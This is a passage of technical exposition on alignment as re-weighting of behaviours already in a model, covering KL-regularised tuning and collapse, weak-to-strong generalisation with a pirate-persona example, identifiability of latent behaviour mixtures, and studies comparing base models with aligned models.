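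One of their measurements is hard to reconcile with pure re-weighting, which would leave d unchanged. They estimated d to be about five times larger for a preference-tuned model than for the pretrained one, and conjectured that tuning makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. The estimate is suggestive at best because it relies on stand-ins for the components, but a tilt within each behaviour could produce such a change.

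### Whether trained models reach the optimum

The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, which real training may not reach. Developers often stop before training converges. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis which found that some common ways of computing the penalty are biased, so training may not optimise the stated objective.

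When β is small, a model can also be far from the optimum and still score nearly as well on the objective. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses the identity from the start of this section to express a model's shortfall as β KL(q‖q*). If the optimum spreads evenly over 100 equally good responses and the trained model always gives the same one, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6. At β = 0.01, the shortfall is only 0.046. With rewards of 0 and 1, a wrong answer in about one case in twenty would lower the objective by the same amount, so restoring the lost variety would improve it only slightly.

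The experiment with "1" and "2" shows such a loss. With the ordinary reward, both answers score 1, so the optimum preserves their ratio in the source, whatever β is. But all but one of the runs ended up giving only one of the answers, in most cases "1", the likelier answer in the source, and in the others "2". These runs cannot all have reached the same optimum, so at least some of the collapse came from the training process. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this kind of collapse as a natural consequence of solving the stated problem correctly, which it is when rewards differ and β is small.

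Dymetman separates two causes of collapse using models small enough for exact calculation. Each response is a sequence of three symbols drawn from a set of three, and it scores 1 if its first and last symbols match. For small β, the optimum spreads probability over all nine matching sequences in the source's proportions. The first model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot represent this optimum. At β = 0.1, training put 97% of the probability on a single sequence. A larger model that could represent the optimum also collapsed when β was small and training started from the source. Starting from a solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse considerably, which suggests that the training path was partly responsible.

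Some indirect evidence also suggests that training can stay close to the optimum. An earlier study found that the average reward during preference tuning grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the source, a result that Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained. The optimum has exactly this property when the rewards form a single normal cluster. The mean reward rises by σ²/β and the divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2·KL). A model that stayed near the optimum as β changed would follow this curve, though other paths might look similar.

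A more direct check would compare a trained model with samples from its own optimum. Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, can produce such samples without any training. It repeatedly picks a random point in a response, has the source model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based mainly on the difference in reward. With enough steps, the distribution of responses converges to q* for that prompt. On a set of maths, knowledge and instruction-following tests, QAlign made fewer errors than the same model trained with DPO, even when the DPO model used the same amount of compute to take a majority vote over many answers. This result doesn't measure how far the DPO model was from its own optimum, because QAlign used a separate reward model and combined many samples into one answer. Comparing single responses from each, with the same reward for both, would show which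 changes in a model's behaviours come from the objective and which come from imperfect training.

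## Teaching a strong model a persona from a weak model's flawed examples

People write the example conversations and make the comparisons that developers use to align models. If a model knows more than these people do, their examples may show the right behaviour but contain mistakes the model would not have made. In 2023, OpenAI researchers proposed studying this problem with a small, weak language model in place of the human teacher and a larger, stronger one as the student. They call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the student ends up better than its teacher.

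Two papers treat the problem as a shift in mixing weights. On this view, the weak model's examples show which behaviour the developer wants, and the strong model already has a better version of it. Training should transfer the mixing weights without the weak model's mistakes.

### A pirate with the wrong facts

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) use a pirate persona as their main example in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*. They told Falcon-7B, a small model, to answer like a pirate and asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. Falcon-7B answered in a pirate's voice but wrongly named John Wayne. GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly names Paul Newman, so they wanted it to learn the pirate's voice and still give the correct answer.

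Their mathematical model replaces questions and answers with numbers. Each question is a vector x, and behaviour k answers it with the number β_k·x plus normally distributed noise of variance σ². The strong model is a mixture of these regressions:

p(y|x) = Σ_k π_k N(y; β_k·x, σ²)

The vectors β_k have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The target is a single behaviour k*, the pirate. The weak model has the right persona but flawed coefficients β_w. These coefficients have an overlap of c = β_w·β_k* with the target, where c is between 0 and 1, and no overlap with the strong model's other behaviours.

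The central assumption is that the target's average answers lie in the convex hull of the average answers of the strong model's behaviours. This is less demanding than requiring the target itself to lie in the span, because it concerns only averages. The assumption holds here because the target is one of the behaviours, although the weak model's answers lie outside the hull.

Suppose the strong model is an ordinary assistant 80% of the time and a pirate 20% of the time, and that the weak pirate's coefficients also have length 1 and an overlap of 0.7 with the target. The squared distance from the target is then 0.6 for the weak model and 1.28 for the strong model's average answer. The weak model is closer because it has the right persona, but part of its error, the part corresponding to John Wayne, is in a direction that neither of the strong model's behaviours takes.

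Somerstep and colleagues represent ordinary fine-tuning as fitting new coefficients to the weak model's answers, with a penalty of strength η for moving away from the strong model's average. The penalty stands for a KL penalty or for stopping early. They prove that, up to a constant factor,

error ≥ (ε_w² + η²ε_P² + η(1 − π_k*)(1 − c)) / (1 + η)²

where ε_w² and ε_P² are the squared distances of the weak model and the source from the target. With a small η, the student copies the weak model's mistakes, and with a large one it never becomes a pirate. The last term is never negative, so the two errors do not cancel. (Expanding the square gives twice that term, so the bound is valid but slightly loose.)

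In the example, the best compromise is η ≈ 0.35, which leaves an error of 0.51. The number of training examples does not appear in the bound, so collecting more cannot bring the error to zero. Random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. If the weak model is right on average but noisier, training on its answers without a penalty converges to the target. With four times the noise variance, training needs about four times as many examples.

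Anyone with access to the strong model's behaviours could remove systematic mistakes by replacing the weak answers with the closest point in the convex hull of those behaviours. In the example, that point is 85% pirate and 15% ordinary assistant, and its error is only 0.045. The projection discards everything that no mix of the strong model's behaviours could have produced, including John Wayne. But nobody can directly access these behaviours in a real language model, so Somerstep and colleagues need an indirect method.

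### Relabelling with in-context examples

Their method has the strong model rewrite the training data:

1. Put a few of the weak model's questions and answers into a prompt.
2. Add another training question and let the strong model answer it.
3. Repeat this for the remaining questions.
4. Fine-tune the strong model on the new answers, leaving out the examples from the prompt.

After some pirate examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about Billy the Kid in a pirate's voice and named Paul Newman. The new answers come from the strong model, so they stay within the span of its behaviours, and the method cannot teach a behaviour the strong model lacks.

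The examples change the weights by Bayes' rule. After m examples (x_j, y'_j), the weight of behaviour k is proportional to

π_k exp(−Σ_j (y'_j − β_k·x_j)² / 2σ²)

The strong model can infer the right persona even though it cannot detect that the examples contain mistakes. The wrong facts lower the examples' probability by about the same factor under every persona, and that factor cancels when the weights are rescaled. This is why the theorem assumes that the weak model's coefficients don't overlap with the other behaviours.

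Fine-tuning on n relabelled answers then gives, up to a constant factor,

error ≤ dσ²/n + Σ_{k≠k*} (π_k/π_k*) e^(−ρm)

where d is the number of coefficients. The first term is the ordinary error of estimating d coefficients from n noisy answers, and relabelling more questions reduces it. The second term comes from relabelled answers in the wrong persona. It grows with the weight of the wrong personas relative to the right one and shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. The rate ρ is c²/(36σ²) for a weak model with systematic errors and 1/(16(σ² + σ'²)) for a noisy one, where σ'² is the extra noise.

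With c = 0.7 and σ² = 0.1, the second term falls to 0.01 after about 44 examples. Halving the overlap between the weak pirate and the real one quadruples the number of examples needed. The persona's initial weight matters much less, since lowering it from 20% to 0.2% raises the number to only about 80. The pirate experiment used five examples, for which the bound is above 2 and guarantees nothing, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

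The formula also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one behaviour. Somerstep and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix, using Xie and colleagues' model of in-context learning, but there they prove only that the relabelled answer converges to the right one, not how fast.

### Results with pirates, mathematics and analogies

In the pirate experiment, four small models (Falcon-7B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B) answered 100 general questions under an instruction to sound like a pirate. The students, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini (both now several generations old), were trained on these answers but not told to be pirates, so they could learn the persona only from the examples. GPT-4o scored the students' responses to 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval, from 1 to 10 for content and for pirate style. Each score is an average of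 ten ratings.

Fine-tuning directly on the weak answers substantially lowered the content score, and worse teachers lowered it more. For example, when the fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", its reply was in a pirate's voice but contained no rhymes, only a statement that it would be instructing the user to find some. Fine-tuning on the relabelled answers instead kept the content score close to the unaltered model's or raised it above that level.

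Somerstep and colleagues also compared relabelling with two techniques from the OpenAI work. In bootstrapping, the weak model trains GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trains GPT-4o-mini. The other adds a term to the training objective that reduces the influence of an unsure teacher. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't allow added terms, so they approximated it by including every question twice, once with the weak answer and once with the strong model's own. The table gives content and style scores for GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA.

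| Weak teacher | Relabelling | Bootstrapping | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.33 / 7.99 | 3.79 / 8.42 | 7.92 / 2.38 |
| Gemma-2B | 7.07 / 7.70 | 5.29 / 8.47 | 6.45 / 5.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.07 / 7.85 | 3.12 / 7.87 | 7.18 / 3.57 |
| Falcon-7B | 7.58 / 5.70 | 2.88 / 4.49 | 6.14 / 3.57 |

Bootstrapping teaches the style but makes the content worse. Including both answers preserves more of the content but teaches less of the style, much as a larger η would in the lower bound. Relabelling avoids most of this trade-off, but its style scores on AlpacaEval ranged only from 4.1 to 6.7, while bootstrapping reached 7.3 to 8.7 with every teacher except Falcon. Style scores also improved in a variant where the strong model first describes the style in one sentence and then follows its own description.

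These averages do not show whether fine-tuning re-weighted the student's existing behaviours or taught it a new one. If it re-weighted them, a style score of 6.7 should come from a mixture of full pirate replies and ordinary ones. A student that had learned to always sound slightly like a pirate would get the same average. The distribution of scores across individual replies would distinguish the two cases.

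In the mathematics experiment, Somerstep and colleagues took answers to word problems from three small models that had been trained on correct solutions. GPT-4o graded the students, giving a point only if both the reasoning and the result matched the answer key. Training on the weak answers did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo on either benchmark, GSM8K or the harder MATH, and often made it substantially worse, while training on relabelled answers improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from relabelled answers. These results are harder to explain in terms of a persona, because it isn't clear which behaviour the weak models' answers demonstrated. It may have been a way of setting out solutions that GPT-3.5-Turbo already used some of the time.

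In the analogy experiment, small models explained scientific topics through analogies, often badly. Llama-2-7B compared the principle of least action to a river that flows down a mountain to minimise its total energy, which explains little about the principle. Relabelling again taught the strong model to use analogies without the loss of accuracy that came with direct training.

In a fourth experiment, the mistakes did carry information about the persona. The aim was for the model to write about women more often in 52 male-dominated occupations. GPT-4o wrote biographies of famous women and then inserted errors, such as calling the astronomer Vera Rubin a botanist. When the strong model had to infer the values behind these texts, the errors no longer cancelled out. The model picked up harmful attitudes, because people who misreport women's achievements often hold such attitudes.

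Somerstep and colleagues therefore skipped the inference and asked the model to improve each biography directly. After fine-tuning on the results, GPT-4o-mini's stories featured women 98% of the time, up from 92%, and its accuracy stayed at 8.8 out of 10. Fine-tuning on the uncorrected biographies lowered its accuracy to 6.8.

### Why relabelling stops short of the target

In the pirate example, the target is a single persona. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, allow any mix as the target and define latent concept shift for a strong model with responses y and a weak one with responses y':

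- The prompts keep their distribution, so p(x) = q(x).
- The strong model's behaviours stay the same, so p(y|x,k) = q(y|x,k).
- The weights p(k|x) and q(k|x) differ.
- The weak model's behaviours may change as well, from p(y'|x,k) to q(y'|x,k), because its own alignment was imperfect.

This definition allows different weight ratios for each prompt, but for estimation they assume shared ratios.

Relabelled data then have the weights

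q̂(k|x) = Σ_j q(j|x) P(k|x,j)

where P(k|x,j) is the average probability that the strong model assigns to behaviour k after reading weak examples of behaviour j. This is the same calculation that turns a true mix into a reported one through a confusion matrix, but relabelling has no step that inverts the matrix.

Suppose the target is 80% plain answers, 15% refusals and 5% flattery, and the strong model starts from its own weights of 60%, 20% and 20%. If it reads the weak responses one at a time and recognises behaviours as well as the classifier in the earlier example, the relabelled data contain about 71% plain answers, 16% refusals and 12.5% flattery, which is more than twice the intended share of flattery. This relabelling is the first round of the EM algorithm, which also needed further rounds to get close to 5%. A developer could imitate those rounds by fine-tuning the model and having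 it relabel the same weak responses again. That would reach the target only if the strong model were right about what each behaviour looks like in the weak model's responses, and latent concept shift does not assume this.

Putting more examples in each prompt helps if the target is a single persona. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, but at a fixed prompt length it never reaches zero, however many questions the model relabels. If the target is a mix of behaviours, more examples can make the result less accurate. A model that infers a single behaviour from the whole prompt will infer plain answering from a long series of examples with the 80/15/5 mix, so almost all of the relabelled data will be plain answers.

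### Weights from one model, behaviours from another

Somerstep and colleagues show that a different procedure does converge to the target.

1. Fit a mixture to the strong model's responses, which gives its behaviours and their current weights.
2. Fit a mixture to the aligned weak model's responses, which gives flawed versions of the behaviours and the target weights.
3. Match each flawed behaviour to the closest one from the source.
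4. Combine the strong model's behaviours with the weak model's weights.

In the running example, the weak model might give plain answers 80% of the time, refusals 15% and flattery 5%, all of them clumsy. The procedure keeps these percentages but not the clumsiness. It needs both datasets because the source has the wrong weights and the weak model's examples show the behaviours done badly.

The first two steps work only if the data determine the mixture. Somerstep and colleagues prove that they do, up to the order of the behaviours, if every behaviour has a known mathematical form and any set of different distributions of this form is linearly independent. Without the known form, linear independence of the behaviours is not enough. Moving half of the flattery into "plain answers", as in the earlier example, leaves three linearly independent behaviours and exactly the same responses. If every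 behaviour is known to be a normal distribution, this change is ruled out, because a blend of two different normal distributions is not normal. No comparable form is known for plain answers or flattery in real text.

They also consider hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes from token to token and the behaviour determines how likely each change is. Here they assume that sequences can be arbitrarily long and that every state has an anchor word, a token that no other state produces. They call the anchor-word assumption fairly strong.

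The matching step also requires squared distances between different behaviours to exceed the largest squared distance between corresponding behaviours by a margin. If the weak model gushes so much that its plain answers look more like the strong model's flattery, and its flattery is so clumsy that it looks more like the strong model's plain answers, the procedure would swap the two. It would then build a model that flatters 80% of the time, and more data would only make the wrong match more certain.

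Given the right match, the error shrinks like N^(−α/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the size of the smaller dataset and α depends on how hard the mixture is to estimate. For mixtures of regressions with constant weights, α = 1/4, so halving the error takes 256 times as much data. If the weights vary with the prompt, α can be 1/2 or 1, and halving the error takes 16 or 4 times as much data.

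Somerstep and colleagues tried a simple version with GPT-4o-mini, assuming that the source was a mixture of a desirable and an undesirable persona. They grouped its responses by similarity with the k-means algorithm, picked the cluster most similar to the weak examples and fine-tuned the model on it. The student learned the persona without becoming less accurate, whereas training on the weak examples reduced accuracy and relabelling transferred the persona only partly. But the target was one of two personas, so the weak examples only had to identify the right cluster. The experiment didn't test whether the procedure can recover a mix such as 80/15/5. They also describe the procedure as idealised and perhaps impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

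### Recovering behaviours that nobody has labelled

Several mixtures of the same behaviours in different proportions contain more information than a single mixture. Suppose two checkpoints of a model mix a pirate persona and an ordinary assistant persona in unknown proportions, and a developer sorts the checkpoints' responses into three kinds.

| | Contains "ahoy" | Mentions being an AI | Neither |
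|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 6% | 18% | 76% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 42% | 6% | 52% |

If only the pirate writes "ahoy" and only the ordinary assistant mentions being an AI, the figures from the two checkpoints determine both personas and their weights. From the first checkpoint to the second, the share of "ahoy" rises by 36 points, mentions of being an AI fall by 12, and everything else falls by 24. Extending this change by half beyond the second checkpoint brings mentions of being an AI to zero. The resulting shares of 60%, 0% and 40% must be the pure pirate's. Going back from the first checkpoint by a sixth of the change brings "ahoy" to zero, and the resulting shares of 0%, 20% and 80% must be the ordinary assistant's. The pirate therefore has a weight of 10% at the first checkpoint and 70% at the second. The first checkpoint alone would have allowed any weight from 6% to 82%.

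*Unsupervised Learning under Latent Label Shift* (Roberts, Mani and colleagues, 2022) develops the general theory. It assumes unlabelled data from several domains, here the checkpoints, that differ only in how frequent each class is. For example, if the caterpillars and butterflies of a species are always common or rare in the same places, one can infer that they belong together even though they look nothing alike. For data that fall into finitely many kinds, the problem is mathematically the same as topic modelling, where each document mixes several topics and each topic has its own word frequencies. The classes are identifiable, except for their names, if there are at least as many domains as classes, the domains' class mixes are linearly independent, and each class has anchors, meaning data that no other class produces. For continuous data, the proof also requires the number of classes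 to be known.

For images, Roberts and colleagues train a classifier to guess which domain an image came from. A perfect classifier gives all the anchors of a class the same probabilities, so clustering the images by these probabilities reduces the problem to a table like the one above. They tested this on two species of butterflies and moths, including photographs of caterpillars. With two domains of very different composition, the method sorted 95% of images correctly by species, against 59% for a method that groups images by appearance. With ten domains of similar composition, the figures were 61% and 59%.

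The estimate is sensitive to imperfect anchors. If the pirate actually mentions being an AI in 5% of its responses, the same table implies pirate weights of 13% and 93% instead of 10% and 70%. A language model's anchors are never exact, because every behaviour gives every possible response a nonzero probability.

The same geometry can test the re-weighting view without anchors. All mixes of two fixed behaviours lie on one straight line, so if a third checkpoint is clearly off the line through the first two, either two behaviours are not enough or the behaviours have changed.

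Other methods use additional measurements instead of anchors. In *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) study a predictor trained at one hospital and used at another, where patients belong to the same unrecorded subgroups but in different proportions. Their formula for the new predictions multiplies each subgroup's weight by its ratio q(k)/p(k), exactly as shared ratios do. To find the subgroups, they use two extra variables from the first hospital. One is a proxy that depends only on the subgroup, such as the region where a patient lives. The other is a summary, such as a physician's notes, through which the patient's records affect the diagnosis.

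Among patients with the same summary, the subgroups occur in different proportions in those with a given diagnosis and those without it, which gives a second mixture. Within each subgroup, the records and the proxy are independent, and this independence replaces the anchors. An eigendecomposition of the two tables then recovers the subgroups in an unknown order. The order doesn't matter because the formula sums over all the subgroups, whereas Somerstep and colleagues have to match behaviours between two models. For a language model, this method might mean comparing answers to unrelated questions within one conversation, provided that the same persona gives all of them.

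Predictions can sometimes be adapted without recovering the hidden classes. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, use proxies to adapt predictions directly, and in their experiments this outperformed methods that reconstruct the hidden variable first. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, consider proxies that cannot tell some of the classes apart. They merge those classes and prove that the right predictor is still identifiable if the domains mix the merged classes in sufficiently different ways and differences within a merged class don't matter for the prediction. A judge that confuses flattery with politeness could therefore still be good enough for predicting response length, but not for reducing flattery.

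### Theories in which weak training works

According to other theories, a strong model can learn from weak labels without relabelling. Somerstep and colleagues discuss three from 2024. Charikar and colleagues assume that training selects the student from a convex set of models, and calculate how much the student improves on its teacher. Lang and colleagues derive an improvement from how the student behaves on neighbouring inputs. Wu and Sahai prove that the student improves on its teacher in a statistical model where it can fit the wrong labels with little harm to its predictions on new data.

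These results don't contradict the lower bound for the pirate, because the two rest on different assumptions about what fine-tuning can change. In the regression model, the student can take on any coefficients, including the weak model's, so it can copy John Wayne. If fine-tuning could only move the student along the line between the ordinary assistant and the pirate, training on the weak answers would itself perform the projection onto the convex hull and leave an error of 0.045. The convex set of Charikar and colleagues works in much the same way. Which result applies depends on whether fine-tuning lets a strong model reproduce its teacher's particular mistakes. The pirate experiments suggest that it does, at least for models trained on full written answers.

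Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study how training affects the strong model's features, the directions in the data to which its neurons respond. In their setup, the correct reward is a sum with one term per task, and each term depends on a single direction. The strong model is a small neural network that has learned from pretraining which low-dimensional subspace contains each task's direction, but not the direction itself. It then draws inputs, mostly from one task's subspace, and a weak model that specialises in that task scores them.

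They prove that a constant fraction of the strong model's neurons for this task find the right direction. The number of training steps needed grows like s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace, regardless of the data's dimension. Neurons for other tasks approximately keep their directions, provided that those tasks have enough neurons and little initial overlap with the trained subspace. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions, a 128-dimensional subspace and two related tasks, neurons that met the theorem's starting conditions reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect. The other task's neurons stayed at about 1.

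Ordinary supervised training on inputs from all directions did worse, even though its labels came from the correct reward rather than a weak model. The second task's neurons drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the first task's direction before the first task's own neurons had converged. Weak-to-strong training did better in this comparison because of the choice of inputs and a transformation of the teacher's scores, not because weak labels helped. Awano and Suzuki note that other algorithms could probably avoid the forgetting too.

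The theorem also assumes a much better teacher than Falcon's pirate, with errors at most of order 1/√s. It doesn't guarantee that the student becomes more accurate than the teacher on the teacher's own task. The student surpasses the teacher because it retains abilities that the teacher never had. This also isn't re-weighting in the strict sense, because fine-tuning turns the neurons towards a direction that none of them represented exactly before, although that direction lies within a subspace supplied by pretraining.

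Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The OpenAI researchers compared the student with its teacher and found, for example, that GPT-4 trained on GPT-2's labels did better than GPT-2. Somerstep and colleagues compare the student with the same strong model before that training. If the teacher scores 50%, and the strong model scores 80% before training and 70% after, the result is a success by the first comparison and a loss of ability by the second.

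Comparing the strong model with its teacher makes sense if the strong model doesn't do the task at all without supervision, because its earlier score is then a poor measure of what it could do. If it already does the task well, as with general questions or school mathematics, comparing it with its own earlier score is more informative. For the pirate, an even stricter baseline would be the unaltered GPT-4o-mini with an instruction to talk like a pirate, which would probably have given accurate answers in the right voice without training. The experiment shows that relabelling can preserve what a model knows, but weak examples would be most useful for behaviours that, unlike a pirate's voice, nobody can describe in an instruction.

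## Comparing aligned models with their base models

Several developers have released both a base model and the aligned model they made from it, so researchers can compare the two. Many of these comparisons test an idea from 2023 that is similar to the re-weighting view.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this hypothesis, in mixture terms, the base model already contains an assistant's way of answering, and alignment raises the weight of that behaviour.

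If alignment teaches so little, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. People judged the model's answers to be at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of 300 new prompts, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had aligned with human feedback, on 65%. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. But only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, and the model responded unsafely to four of the ten malicious test prompts.

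The result shows that alignment can work with little data, but not that it only re-weights existing behaviours. A thousand examples could also teach a model a new behaviour, such as ending every answer with the same invented word.

### Ranking the aligned model's tokens

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing models token by token.

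1. Give the aligned model a question and let it write an answer, always choosing the likeliest token.
2. At each position, give the base model the question and everything the aligned model has written so far.
3. Look up where the aligned model's next token stands in the base model's ranking.

A position is unshifted if the aligned model's token is the base model's top choice, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted otherwise. Over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and about 8% were shifted. For three pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, the shifted share was 5% to 7%.

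The shifted tokens mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carried an answer's content were usually unshifted. In one answer, for example, the aligned model wrote "Chihuahua", which was also the base model's first choice. The two models differed most at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the aligned model's choice ranked, on average, among the base model's top five.

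Lin and colleagues then tested how well a base model could do without further training. Their prompt, about 1,000 tokens long, contained a general description of a helpful assistant and three example exchanges. In one example, the assistant politely declines to help a user torture a friend who stole money. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses to 1,000 instructions on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

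| Model | Base, question alone | Base, three examples | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

By Bayes' rule, the examples give more weight to the behaviours more likely to have produced them, so these scores are good evidence that the base models already had an assistant-like behaviour. But the scores for some of the six qualities, such as clarity and engagement, largely reflect style. Lin and colleagues also say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training.

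### Why agreement on tokens proves less than it seems

In the token comparison, the base model only continues text that the aligned model has already started. Suppose the assistant behaviour has a weight of 1% in the base model, and each token of a typical assistant's opening is twice as likely under that behaviour as under the others. After ten such tokens, the odds of the assistant behaviour have risen from 1:99 to 1,024:99, which is a weight of 91%. From then on, the base model predicts almost the same tokens as a pure assistant would.

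The re-weighting view therefore predicts that the two models will agree late in an answer. Other views predict this too, because base models are good at continuing whatever text they are given. Even if alignment had taught the model an entirely new style, the base model might still guess most of the next words after reading a paragraph of it.

A single token can also determine whether an answer is correct. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, give the example of a word problem about the price of some pastries. The aligned model correctly calculates the total as $694. Given the same working, the base model's first choice for the first digit of the total was 8 instead of 6. Counting shifted positions gives this digit the same weight as a change from "The" to "Therefore".

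Small differences also compound, because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose the aligned model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, and the base model gives each a probability of 0.8. Every position is unshifted, yet the base model is about 17 billion times less likely to produce the whole answer.

Exact re-weighting can produce a gap of that size only if the assistant behaviour was almost absent from the base model. Re-weighting multiplies the probability of a response by Σ_k w_k p(k|y), an average of the weight ratios (described in the section on preference tuning), so no response can become more likely by a factor larger than the largest ratio. If the assistant behaviour has a probability of 1% in the base model, that ratio is at most 100. To produce the gap in the 200-token example, the behaviour's initial probability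 would have to be below one in 17 billion.

A stricter test is to add up the log probability ratios over a whole answer. Under re-weighting, the total cannot exceed a fixed limit, here log 100 or about 4.6, however long the answer is. Lin and colleagues found that the difference between the models shrinks as an answer goes on, as this limit requires, but they report averages for each position, not totals for each answer. Ranks also don't show cases where the aligned model keeps the base model's first choice and only gives it a higher probability.

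Compounding can also support the re-weighting view. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives how a small change in one token's probability affects the share of aligned answers. The effect is the change times the probability that the model reaches that point, times the difference the token makes to the chance of an aligned answer. Suppose that answers to a harmful request are safe 95% of the time if they open with "I cannot" and 10% of the time otherwise. If nothing after the opening changes, raising the probability of that opening from 20% to 60% raises the share of safe answers from 27% to 61%, purely by re-weighting the two behaviours.

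### Recovering whole answers from the base model

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared complete answers instead. They began with the common complaint that an aligned model's answers to a question are all alike. On 434 controversial questions, two answers from the base version of Llama-2-7B shared 17% of their distinct words on average, compared with 36% for the chat version.

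They attribute most of this loss of diversity to two changes. Alignment filters out useless answers, such as a block of computer code in reply to an ordinary question. When a base answer contained information that the chat answer lacked, the base answer was usually unhelpful. Alignment also combines information that the base model spreads over several answers. The average answer grew from 37 to 412 words, and the chat model mostly presented both sides where the base model mostly argued either "yes" or "no".

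Filtering is easy to explain as re-weighting. Combining is harder, because changing how often a model gives a "yes" answer or a "no" answer doesn't merge the two into a balanced one. Re-weighting could still account for the change if the base model already wrote balanced answers occasionally, and it did in a relatively small share of cases. But those answers may not have been as thorough as the chat model's.

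Lake and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat model's answers with the base model by prompting alone. Example answers from the chat model brought the base model's answers closer to the chat model's than examples written by people did, and choosing examples similar to the question helped further. With the best prompts, the word overlap between base and chat answers was 0.33 on 50 open-ended questions, compared with 0.34 between two chat answers. On the controversial questions, the corresponding figures were 0.31 and 0.36. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment captures the useful part of what the base model does without extending it.

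However, the best prompts included a summary of the chat model's own answer to the question. Given a summary of yesterday's news, a base model could similarly write about events it knew nothing of. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can express such an answer, but not that it would have produced the same content without the summary. Lake and colleagues also tested only whether any of five samples came close to the chat answer. Estimating a weight ratio would require knowing how often the base model's samples do so.

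### What more training examples add

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) calls the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step reasoning. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where b depends on the model and the task. If alignment taught only a format, accuracy should have levelled off early.

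They also had GPT-4o classify the mistakes. After 100 training examples, the models made few format errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. This rules out the simplest mixture, in which the base model has only two behaviours, one that solves problems in the right format and one that fails at both. Every error rate would then depend on a single weight, so format and reasoning errors would level off together. To fit the results, the mixture needs at least a third behaviour, which uses the right format but reasons badly. Training would first have to move weight into this behaviour and then out again. Alternatively, training may have improved the reasoning itself.

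Another of their experiments casts doubt on the evidence from *LIMA*. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 *LIMA* examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The first solved 14.7% of the problems in the GSM8K test and the second solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers on these problems, using the prompt from *LIMA*, it preferred the first model's answer 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24% of the time. A model can evidently be preferred for its assistant-like manner even when its answers are wrong, and preferences were the main evidence for the hypothesis.

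Raghavendra and colleagues also tested knowledge, using 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. Before either model had seen the events, the base model answered 8 direct questions correctly, and a version trained on multi-step questions answered 32. That training contained no information about the events, so the base model scored low partly because it used its existing knowledge poorly. After the researchers supplied the facts, the trained version also learned and used them better than the base model did. Fine-tuning can therefore add knowledge as well as help a model use what it already knows, although alignment does not typically involve teaching a model the news.

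### Putting a number on "superficial"

Part of this dispute is about words, since the original hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "format". Chen and colleagues define a change as superficial if retraining only the output layer can reproduce it. This layer is the last step of the computation and turns the model's internal summary of the text so far into scores for the next token. They trained the base model's output layer to imitate the chat model's token probabilities and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table shows the results for Llama-2-13B.

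| | Base | New output layer | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K problems solved | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmfulness score (lower is better) | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

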